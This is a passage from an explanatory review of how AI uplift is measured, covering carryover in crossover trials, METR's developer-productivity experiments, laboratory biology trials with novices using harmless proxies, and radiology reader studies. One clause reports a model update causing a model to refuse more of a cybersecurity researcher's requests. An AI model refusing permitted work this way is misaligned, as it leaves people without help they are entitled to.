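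The 17-point loss can't be used directly in the crossover formula, because the quiz measured understanding of the library rather than speed or success at the coding task. Shen and Tamkin also grouped the AI users by how they worked. The four who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and the two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups were small and self-selected, so the figures are useful for little more than forming hypotheses.

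### Logic puzzles with optional help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, let participants choose whether to use AI, but randomised how many points they lost for using it. The 124 people in the analysis used clues to put six objects in order. They worked unaided for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then unaided again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed one object's position and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI.

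In the last phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and those who had never asked placed 3.86. This comparison has the same weakness as the split between direct answers and hints. Of the 82 people with access to help, 33 never asked for any, and they may have been better at the puzzles to begin with.

Comparing the randomised groups is fairer but gives a weaker result. Between the first and last phases, speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. Harmful carryover would produce this order, but so could chance, because the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups has a t-statistic of only 1.30. Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups. The cheap-help group took longer per puzzle, 112 seconds against 92 without AI, which is the study's clearest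 sign of a causal effect.

Wu and colleagues also estimated the share of time people spent reasoning before asking for help. People who spent a larger share improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement after adjusting for initial ability. This fits the idea that AI harms later work when it replaces thinking, but the paper makes clear that the finding is a correlation, because nobody was assigned to think first.

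### When the AI teaches

Using AI can also improve later unaided work. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 people a short lesson on professional writing and then had them practise rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, practise without it, or not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter unaided. The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed about a quarter as much.

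People who practised writing cover letters with the AI tool learned from it, even though it did the work for them, as GPT-5 did with the fractions. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool, which suggests that they learned from the example. A rewritten letter is a worked example of the lesson's principles, and a reader can copy its layout and brevity next time, whereas the answer to one fraction problem is not much help with the next. Practising without AI also taught people almost nothing about cover letters, so the AI group lost little by letting the tool do the work.

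In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a gain in a setting closer to ordinary study. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with AI either allowed or forbidden. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56%. The students allowed AI were also caught cheating, or admitted it, more often, which Contractor and Reyes calculate could explain about a third of the gain.

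Their essays show how large a crossover's error in this direction could be. On a ten-point scale, AI access raised essay quality by 0.25 points while students had it, and by 0.31 points a week later when they wrote without it. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but if both were accurate, a crossover with a one-week washout would measure a benefit of about 0.1 points, less than half the true one.

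Gains like these may be the more common result in studies designed around learning. Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and report an average effect of +0.18 standard deviations. However, many of those experiments tested AI set up as a tutor, while an uplift study usually gives people an assistant set up to complete the task. In contrast, participants in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) held more discs in a game when they had AI help, about 27 out of 64 against 22, but showed no reliable advantage in later rounds without it.

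The direction of AI's effect on later unaided work can even differ between people in the same trial. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with AI and later did a task without it. On that later task, only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group. A crossover trial that included both senior and junior lawyers could therefore underestimate AI's benefit for one group but not the other.

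### How long carryover lasts

The randomised studies that found harm mostly measured it within minutes of removing the AI. Grace Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and say they don't know whether the deficit lasts for hours or days. Bastani and colleagues held the exam in the same class session as the practice, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz just after the coding task. These results apply directly to a crossover study that switches conditions within a session, because the gap there is also minutes. They don't show whether a week's pause would be long enough for the deficit to fade.

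Evidence of longer-lasting loss exists but is harder to apply. Grace Liu and colleagues cite Barcaui (2025), a randomised trial with undergraduates, as evidence of lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months and compared earlier and later adopters of AI. Monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months of adoption, and the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The study did not randomise who adopted AI. The students also had AI available throughout, so the study bears on how a loss builds up, not how fast it fades after people stop using AI.

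The gains persisted in longer follow-ups. Lira and colleagues retested people a day later and found the advantage undiminished, at 0.41 standard deviations. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead after a week, about three quarters of the original gain, so a one-week washout between conditions would have removed little of the carryover.

Whether a washout would remove the harm depends on what caused the harm. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels more laborious. That impression might well fade overnight, but a week's pause wouldn't make up for missed practice. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by randomly assigning people to be tested immediately or a week later, with a control group at each point. Outside the laboratory, though, participants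 may keep using AI during the pause, and some may then decline to do the unaided half, as software developers have done.

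## METR's two trials with software developers

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, the developers were slower with AI. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR did not trust the result.

Both trials use the same design. Each developer lists real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from a project they already work on, and forecasts how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developer does the work and reports the time it took. Because tasks are randomised individually, the same developer works in both conditions.

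*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must list their tasks before the coin toss so that the work is fixed and the study can measure how long it takes. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or finished code changes. AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces.

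The trials measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not developers used it. In the first trial, the researchers checked a sample of screen recordings and found that developers prompted no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed.

### What randomising tasks gains and assumes

With only 16 developers in its first trial, METR needed the precision that comes from having everyone work in both conditions.

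Suppose each developer does *m* tasks, and stable differences between developers account for a share ρ of the variation in task times. If AI changes everyone's times equally, a trial that randomises people needs

1 + *m*ρ / (1 − ρ)

times as many developers for the same precision. With 15 tasks each and ρ = 0.2, that is 4.75 times as many, or 76 developers instead of 16. The advantage shrinks if researchers can predict task times in advance. Becker and colleagues found that once they accounted for the forecasts, it mattered little which developer did a task. If ρ is only 0.05, a trial that randomises people needs 29.

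This design assumes that the time a task takes depends on its own assignment, and not on whether the developer did other tasks with AI. There is good reason to doubt this in software development, where a developer who let AI write a function last week may have to repair it unaided this week without having understood it. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, cite an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people who had built software with unrestricted AI failed 77% of later maintenance tasks without AI, compared with 39% for people who had used AI with more structure. Spillover can also help, for example when an AI's explanation of an unfamiliar part of the project is still useful the next day.

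Assigning each of many tasks by coin toss gives some protection that a two-round crossover lacks. In the crossover, anyone who starts with AI does their only unaided task straight after using it. With a coin toss for each task and a random order, aided and unaided tasks each follow an AI task about half the time. If having just used AI adds six minutes to the next task, whatever its condition, both averages rise by three minutes and the difference between them doesn't change. If it adds six minutes only to unaided tasks, AI will look three minutes better than it is.

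But developers in the first trial knew which tasks allowed AI and chose the order in which they did them. Someone who did the unaided tasks first, while fresh, would have made work with AI look slower, even if no task affected the next. Becker and colleagues heard of nobody doing this but could not rule it out.

### Early 2025: slower with AI

The first trial used AI tools from February to June 2025. Its 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large, mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

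Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The raw difference was larger, at 34%. By chance, the coin had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks, which the developers expected to take 116 minutes unaided, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the regression

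log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

and converted β into a percentage change, exp(β) − 1. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the assignment could not have influenced them. The other versions of the regression that the researchers tried also showed a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues checked whether the format had produced the result. Developers left 13 tasks unfinished through lack of time, seven with AI disallowed and six with it allowed, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks, to test whether inexperience explained the slowdown, also changed little, though fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues also warn that a speedup among long-standing AI users could be misleading. If heavy use has weakened a developer's unaided skills, AI will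 look more helpful because the developer has become worse at working without it. This is the same carryover as in the fraction experiments, but built up over months before the trial.

It is harder to say how far the 19% slowdown applies elsewhere. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, treats the trial as one of many that researchers might have run with other developers and projects. If the results of such trials vary as much as those of medical and economic trials do, the average effect could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that it is a slowdown. These figures depend heavily on the fields chosen for comparison, since a single trial can't show how much trials differ. The narrower interval of 2% to 39% covers only the uncertainty for this kind of developer on this kind of project.

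The first trial also tested tools that are now old. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and coding agents, which carry out long pieces of work by themselves, spread widely over the rest of that year.

### Late 2025: the developers who would not work without AI

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The dataset covers more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for distrusting them.

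| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is distinguishable from zero. The change since the first trial is somewhat clearer. If one treats the trials as independent, each later result differs from the first by slightly more than two standard errors. But METR changed the tools, the pay and most of the developers between the trials, so better AI is only one possible cause. Even the ten returning developers are a selected group, because they were still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

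METR (2026) reports that a growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. One participant in the first trial later wrote that they had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

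Developers decline to take part or withhold tasks before random assignment, so the comparison remains fair for the tasks that are left. But the trial then measures AI's effect only for developers who are willing to work without it, on tasks they are willing to do that way.

Other problems arose after the coin toss and can make the comparison unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if AI was disallowed, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the unaided tasks that would have taken longest, the average time without AI comes out too short and AI's benefit too small. Time was also hard to measure when developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, while counting only the minutes of attention may make it look fast. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed between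 conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 120 minutes unaided. AI cuts seven of them to 108 minutes each. The other three suit AI well, and it cuts those to 48 minutes each. The average with AI is 90 minutes, a saving of 25%.

If the developer withholds the three tasks that suit AI best, because they might have to do them without AI, the coin flip applies only to the other seven, and the trial measures a saving of 10%.

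Withholding tasks can make a saving look like a slowdown. If AI slowed the seven ordinary tasks to 132 minutes each but still cut the three withheld tasks to 48 minutes each, it would save 11% of the time over all ten. The trial would show a 10% slowdown because it would include only the seven ordinary tasks.

One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours unaided. Leaving out a single task like this can greatly change the measured time saving, depending on how the analyst averages. For example, if AI saves 10% on each of ten two-hour tasks and cuts an eleventh from 20 hours to two, the total falls from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. METR's regression averages proportional changes, which gives long and short tasks equal weight and yields a saving of 26%. Without the long task, both methods give 10%.

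All of this assumes that developers can tell which tasks suit AI, which is not obvious because they badly misjudged its average effect. The first trial suggests that they can. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time saving they forecast grew, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third. They were far too optimistic overall but ranked the tasks roughly correctly by how much AI would help. It therefore seems sound for METR to conclude that its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, provided that "speedup" means time saved on the tasks developers now do.

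The value of the developers' work did not necessarily rise by more than the trial measured. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ widely when people change what they work on. If nobody would have spent 20 hours on a task before AI, doing it in two hours with AI does not really save 18. A trial that included every withheld task would better estimate the time saved, but might overstate the employer's gain.

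### An outside estimate of what is missing

METR released the data, and in March 2026 the blogger TFD used them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) to examine how much the selection could matter. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

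TFD then makes a rough adjustment that assumes half the tasks are missing and that their gains exceed those of the observed tasks by the difference between the 5% and 12% groups. It also assumes that half the developers are missing and that all of them resemble the developer who gained most. Together, these assumptions give an estimated speedup of about 20%.

TFD acknowledges that this adjustment cannot correct for missing data, and it chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference between tasks. Treating half of all developers as equal to the best of those observed also favors AI. But the adjustment can only extrapolate from tasks that people were willing to submit. The 20-hour task that takes two hours with AI is a saving of 90%, far more than any of these estimates. The 20% is therefore evidence that selection could plausibly triple the measured effect, but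 it isn't an upper limit.

### Randomising people, or setting the task

One alternative that METR lists is to randomise developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Doing some tasks with AI could then not affect how a developer did the others unaided, because nobody would switch between the two. Developers would also have less reason to select individual tasks, but only if the assignment covers all their work. If it covers only the tasks they submit, they can still hold back the best ones and do them with AI outside the study.

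METR expects this design to be less precise and to make refusals worse, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely. Suppose that 30 of every 100 developers would halve their time with AI and the other 70 would save 10%, for an average saving of 22%. If the 30 all refuse to join, the trial measures a saving of 10%, just as it did when people withheld tasks. If they join but leave when they are assigned to the unaided group, the distortion is worse, because only that group loses such developers. The first fraction experiment had a similar problem because its exclusion rule removed weak members from only one group.

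Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial might reduce refusals under either design. METR could also set the tasks itself, so that developers could not withhold any. Much of the earlier work on coding assistants used set tasks, and Becker and colleagues cite two such studies in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster. In the second, developers built a very basic web server, a small job with no existing code to understand and probably many examples in the model's training data. Set tasks therefore lose the developers' familiarity with a large project, which seems to have made AI least useful in METR's first trial.

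Small crossover studies of coding assistants take an hour or two rather than the weeks METR's trials require, so few people have reason to refuse. But each person switches conditions only once, which makes the results more vulnerable to carryover than METR's. Burelli and colleagues ran such a study with students at universities in Bari and Copenhagen, recording brain activity, eye movements and other physical signals. When students used AI, the ratio between two kinds of brain wave was lower during the first task, and they blinked more during the second. The researchers interpret both as signs of lower mental engagement.

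Neither difference is reported for both tasks. Carryover or fatigue could explain this, but so could chance, because the researchers compared several signals in each round. Of the two differences, only the one on the second task could itself be a carryover effect.

The other weakness of a crossover with 16 programmers is its small size. If each programmer does two tasks, the standard error of the AI effect is about 2.8 times what it would be if the same 16 people did 246 equally variable tasks in total. Carryover is even harder to detect. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.6, the carryover gap would have to be about 2.5 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A crossover this small could therefore find no order effect even if there were one large enough to matter.

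Burelli and colleagues also cite a within-subject study by Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) in which the coding assistant Copilot improved neither speed nor success, yet 79% of participants preferred it. Like the developers in METR's first trial, these programmers had worked both with and without AI assistance, and their preference for the tool did not indicate how much it sped them up.

### Measuring uplift when nobody works unaided

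METR has since published several studies that need no unaided group. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, asking them to compare their work with what they could have done without AI (METR, 2026). The median answers were a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the wording of the question, and a threefold increase in speed. A survey avoids the refusals, but it relies on the same judgement that was wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about that finding. Only about 2% of people contacted by email responded, so the survey has its own selection problem.

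Researchers can also use records of work instead of asking people. METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code to find an upper bound on the time saved. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which METR's trials avoided by fixing tasks in advance.

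METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered a whole company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The speed of model improvement is closer to what people worried about rapid AI progress want to know than the time it takes to fix a bug. But with no comparison group, METR had to use judgement to separate the effect of AI from everything else that had changed at the company.

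METR's newest experiment, a pilot published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, returns to random assignment, giving each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

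This format removes both kinds of selection that undermined the second trial. Participants don't choose the task, so they cannot withhold it, and they have little reason to refuse to take part because everyone gets a capable model. However, the result covers only one task, and it measures the gain from one model to the next. To convert the 1.8 into an uplift over working without AI, METR would need to know how much Opus 4.6 adds on the same task, which would require a group with no AI access.

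## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices in biology

Biosecurity researchers run uplift studies to find out whether AI could help an untrained person do laboratory work that might be misused. Models score well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether a novice could follow the model's advice at the bench. Two studies tested novices in real laboratories with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) describes a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, run by the research organisation Active Site in Massachusetts.

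Both studies assigned each person to one condition, either AI and the internet or the internet alone. A crossover would work poorly here because people keep a laboratory skill once they learn it. Suppose that 70% of novices learn a technique in a month with AI and 50% without it. Suppose also that nobody forgets the technique, and that anyone who hasn't learned it has the same chances in the second month. Both groups of a crossover would then end at 85%. The AI-first group would score 15 points lower with AI than without it, and the other group would score 35 points higher. The average measured gain would be 10 points, half the true gain of 20. A washout wouldn't help unless it lasted long enough for people to forget the technique. Teaching a different technique in the second month would help only partly, because people would already be familiar with the equipment.

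A trial with separate groups is less precise than a crossover with the same number of people. At the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, a two-group trial of 153 people is about as precise as a crossover of 31 people without carryover. The groups can also differ in average ability by chance, typically by about 0.6 standard deviations for two groups of five people from the same population and about 0.16 for two groups of 76.

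### Ten novices at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos participants were employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Both groups had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a routine procedure in biology. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

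The 95% interval for this 40-point difference is about −16 to 73 points, calculated with the method Hong and colleagues use for theirs. On a second attempt, one more person in each group succeeded, making the totals four against two, although the paper gives a total of three for the internet group.

Each day's work depended on the previous day's, so people who failed early couldn't show whether they could do the later work. All five people with AI completed the first day, and three completed the second. In the internet group, four completed the first day, but only one completed the second. Everyone who reached the third day completed it, so the four people in the internet group who didn't reach it might also have managed it easily.

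Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing the one before. This would show which steps AI helps with. But if researchers give people the product of a step they failed, the study no longer measures whether they could complete the whole procedure alone, which matters more for judging misuse.

A specialist also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with the wording of a prompt. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown, because this help would narrow the difference between the groups if the internet group got stuck more often, but widen it if the AI group got better advice than novices could have found on their own.

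### Eight weeks at Active Site

The Active Site trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates. The 77 people in the AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

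| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
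| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and the main result compares four successes in one group with five in the other. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. By the same planning formula, a 90% chance would have required about 440 people in each group, each attending for eight weeks.

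After seeing how few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but it can't distinguish a modest uplift from none.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, usually at least 35 sessions, the difference was 17 points, with an interval from 1 to 32. But attendance happens after random assignment, so comparing everyone assigned is safer. That comparison gives a difference of 14 points, with an interval that includes zero.

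The groups differed slightly by chance. In the AI group, 15 people had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 7 in the internet group. The AI group also averaged about one point lower on a test of nonverbal reasoning that predicted success at growing cells.

### How sequence still matters

People had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. In the AI group, 53 people did so, and 26% of them went on to produce the virus. In the internet group, 42 did so, and 21% of them produced it. The AI group's success rate was 1.23 times the internet group's among people who reached the virus task, but 1.54 times among all participants. About half of the AI group's apparent advantage in producing a virus came from more of its members reaching that task.

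Even the comparison of 26% with 21% does not cleanly measure AI's help with the virus task, because the 53 people probably include some who would have failed to grow cells without AI and who may also have been weaker at the next task. The exclusion rule in the first fraction experiment caused a similar problem.

Active Site relaxed one such barrier during the trial. Participants first had to show they could measure small volumes of liquid accurately. So few managed it at first that the researchers lowered the standard for moving on on the second day, and they let anyone still failing after ten days start the next tasks anyway. Without these changes, the measuring task could have kept people from attempting any others.

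Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who never starts a task also fails every later step in it, so a lead at the first step can persist to the last even if AI helps with nothing in between. Using a model of how far people got, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

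After meeting the early requirements, participants could largely choose which task to work on. Those with AI requested materials for assembling DNA sooner, but they didn't request the right ones any sooner, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. The time they spent on this left less for other work. The comparison for each task still fairly measures how many people complete it when they can choose among several. But it doesn't isolate how much AI helps someone who is working on that task, and it's unknown whether it overstates or understates that help.

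Because the trial had a fixed deadline, its success rates depended partly on speed. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45. With more time, the internet group might have caught up. This seems to have happened with measuring liquids, where the median times were two and three days but the final success rates differed by only 4 points. Growing cells sooner also left people more time to produce a virus. The RNA task only opened at session 23, so its low success rates may partly reflect a lack of time.

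Training before a trial affects whether researchers measure first use of AI or practised use. Active Site gave all 153 participants a four-hour introduction to AI before assigning them to groups. Because both groups had the training, the difference between them reflects access to AI. But four hours does not make someone an expert user, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues think the trial may understate what novices who were more proficient with AI could achieve. That is plausible, although participants who used AI more did not do detectably better at growing cells.

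### Problems that practitioners report

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, March 2026), which reports on the interviews with 16 researchers, discusses several problems that also affect trials with separate groups. Six of the 16 studies discussed were in biology. The median study had 110 participants, fewer than in Active Site's trial.

If people in the control group use AI, the estimated effect of AI moves towards zero. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. The interviewees suggested keeping the groups apart, restricting their computers, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to breaking the rules.

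Active Site put the groups in separate rooms and blocked AI on the computers it supplied. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, 65 denied it and seven gave no answer. If all eleven who admitted it or didn't answer had used AI as effectively as the AI group, the measured effect would have shrunk by about 14%. AI use in the internet group is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless many more people used it than admitted it.

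Active Site's control group could not see even the AI summaries in search results, which novices outside a trial can now read without looking for them. If these summaries help, the trial overstates how much a chatbot would add for someone who already has them, though it still correctly estimates the gain over an internet without AI.

Changing the model during a trial can raise or lower the estimated effect of AI help. A new model may be more capable, but an update can also make a model refuse more requests, as happened to the cybersecurity researcher mentioned earlier. At Active Site, the AI group got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair. If the new models were better, the estimate is slightly too high for the models available in June and too low for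 the new ones.

Improvements in the models since the trial matter more. In a project by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's estimate is therefore probably too low for current models, but only a new trial could show by how much.

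Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, and participants' expectations could bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists threats of both kinds: control participants can become discouraged, which inflates the estimate, or work harder to prove themselves, which shrinks it. Excitement about a new tool can also inflate the estimate at first and then fade, so it is more of a concern over three days than over eight weeks.

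The Active Site data show little sign of discouragement. In each group, 64 people met the attendance requirement, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. But between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while the internet group came to think it would have helped them more.

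As people get better at using AI, an uplift estimate from people new to it becomes too low, even for the same model. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that if a study were repeated with the same people six months later, the results would be hard to compare because the participants would be more familiar with AI. A larger uplift in a 2026 trial than in Active Site's could therefore come from better models, more skilled users or both.

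Within a single trial, participants' skill with AI can also differ between the groups by chance, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The interviewees suggested remedies such as measuring this skill beforehand and balancing the groups on it. Active Site balanced its groups only by whether people attended in the morning or the afternoon.

### What the May 2026 guidelines ask for

The guidelines treat order mainly as something to check in the analysis. Under Guideline 29, researchers should test whether their results depend on learning, task order, the timing of effects and changes in the AI system. Under other guidelines, they should record when people start and finish each task, report results with and without adjustment for time, and keep extra training separate from AI access.

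The advice for researchers includes testing the full procedure on other people before the first session, to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard, and measuring participants' AI skill and task performance before assigning them to groups. Active Site did run pilot tests, but they made the tasks look easier than they proved to be. It collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had worked in their assigned groups for several days. That work could have changed their reported attitudes to AI, though not their education.

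The guidelines also recommend a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial like Active Site's would then need about 760 people in each group, rather than about 440, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This makes a trial with separate groups harder to run and a crossover more attractive, but the guidelines don't cover when a crossover is suitable, how to counterbalance it or how long a washout should be. Checking for order effects afterwards is a poor substitute, since small crossovers can rarely detect carryover.

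## Clinicians reading the same cases with and without AI

In reader studies, medical researchers ask several clinicians, known as readers, to judge a set of past cases with and without AI. This is possible because a radiologist can look at an old scan twice, whereas a novice who has learned a laboratory technique can't attempt it again as a beginner. The researchers already know the right answers from biopsies, other scans or a panel of senior doctors. They usually compare the readers' sensitivity (the share of diseased patients who get a positive reading) and specificity (the share of healthy patients who get a negative one).

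Reusing cases saves a lot of work because some scans are much harder than others. If the correlation between two readings of the same scan is 0.6, giving readers different scans in the two conditions takes 2.5 times as many readings for the same precision. But reusing cases adds a second kind of carryover. Readers can carry over a way of working, as the paralegals could, and they can also remember individual patients.

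### Three ways to read a scan twice

In the quickest format, the reader judges a scan alone, then sees the AI's output and can revise the answer at once. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. Six radiologists read the same 375 chest X-rays in two sessions a month apart, each time first without AI and then with software that highlights suspicious areas. The software was tuned to miss as little as possible in one session and to raise fewer false alarms in the other.

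With the first version, sensitivity to opacities (shadows in the lung, such as nodules) rose from 88.7% to 92.0%, while specificity fell from 54.8% to 52.3%. But the aided reading was always a second look at an image the radiologist had already studied. Radiologists might have found some of the extra opacities on a second look without AI, and only a comparison group that read each image twice unaided could show how many. Tomiyama and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with learning and fatigue, and call their comparison of aided with unaided reading exploratory.

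The format matches one real use of AI, in which a doctor reaches a conclusion and then checks it against the software. The second look is then part of the software's effect, so the estimated effect on accuracy may be fair. The estimated time saving isn't, because a doctor who works this way has to do both readings. The aided readings took 41% to 46% less time than the unaided ones, so if the first reading takes 100 seconds, the two together take more than 150.

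Tomiyama and colleagues have more confidence in their comparison of the two software versions, because the radiologists used them a month apart and in random order. Their main result is that specificity for opacities with AI was 57.3% with the version that raised fewer false alarms and 52.3% with the other. However, the radiologists' unaided readings in the same sessions already differed by 4.3 points, at 59.1% and 54.8%. The first version then lowered specificity by 1.8 points and the second by 2.5, so the software accounts for 0.7 points of the five-point difference. The rest comes from how the radiologists happened to judge the images before they saw any AI marks.

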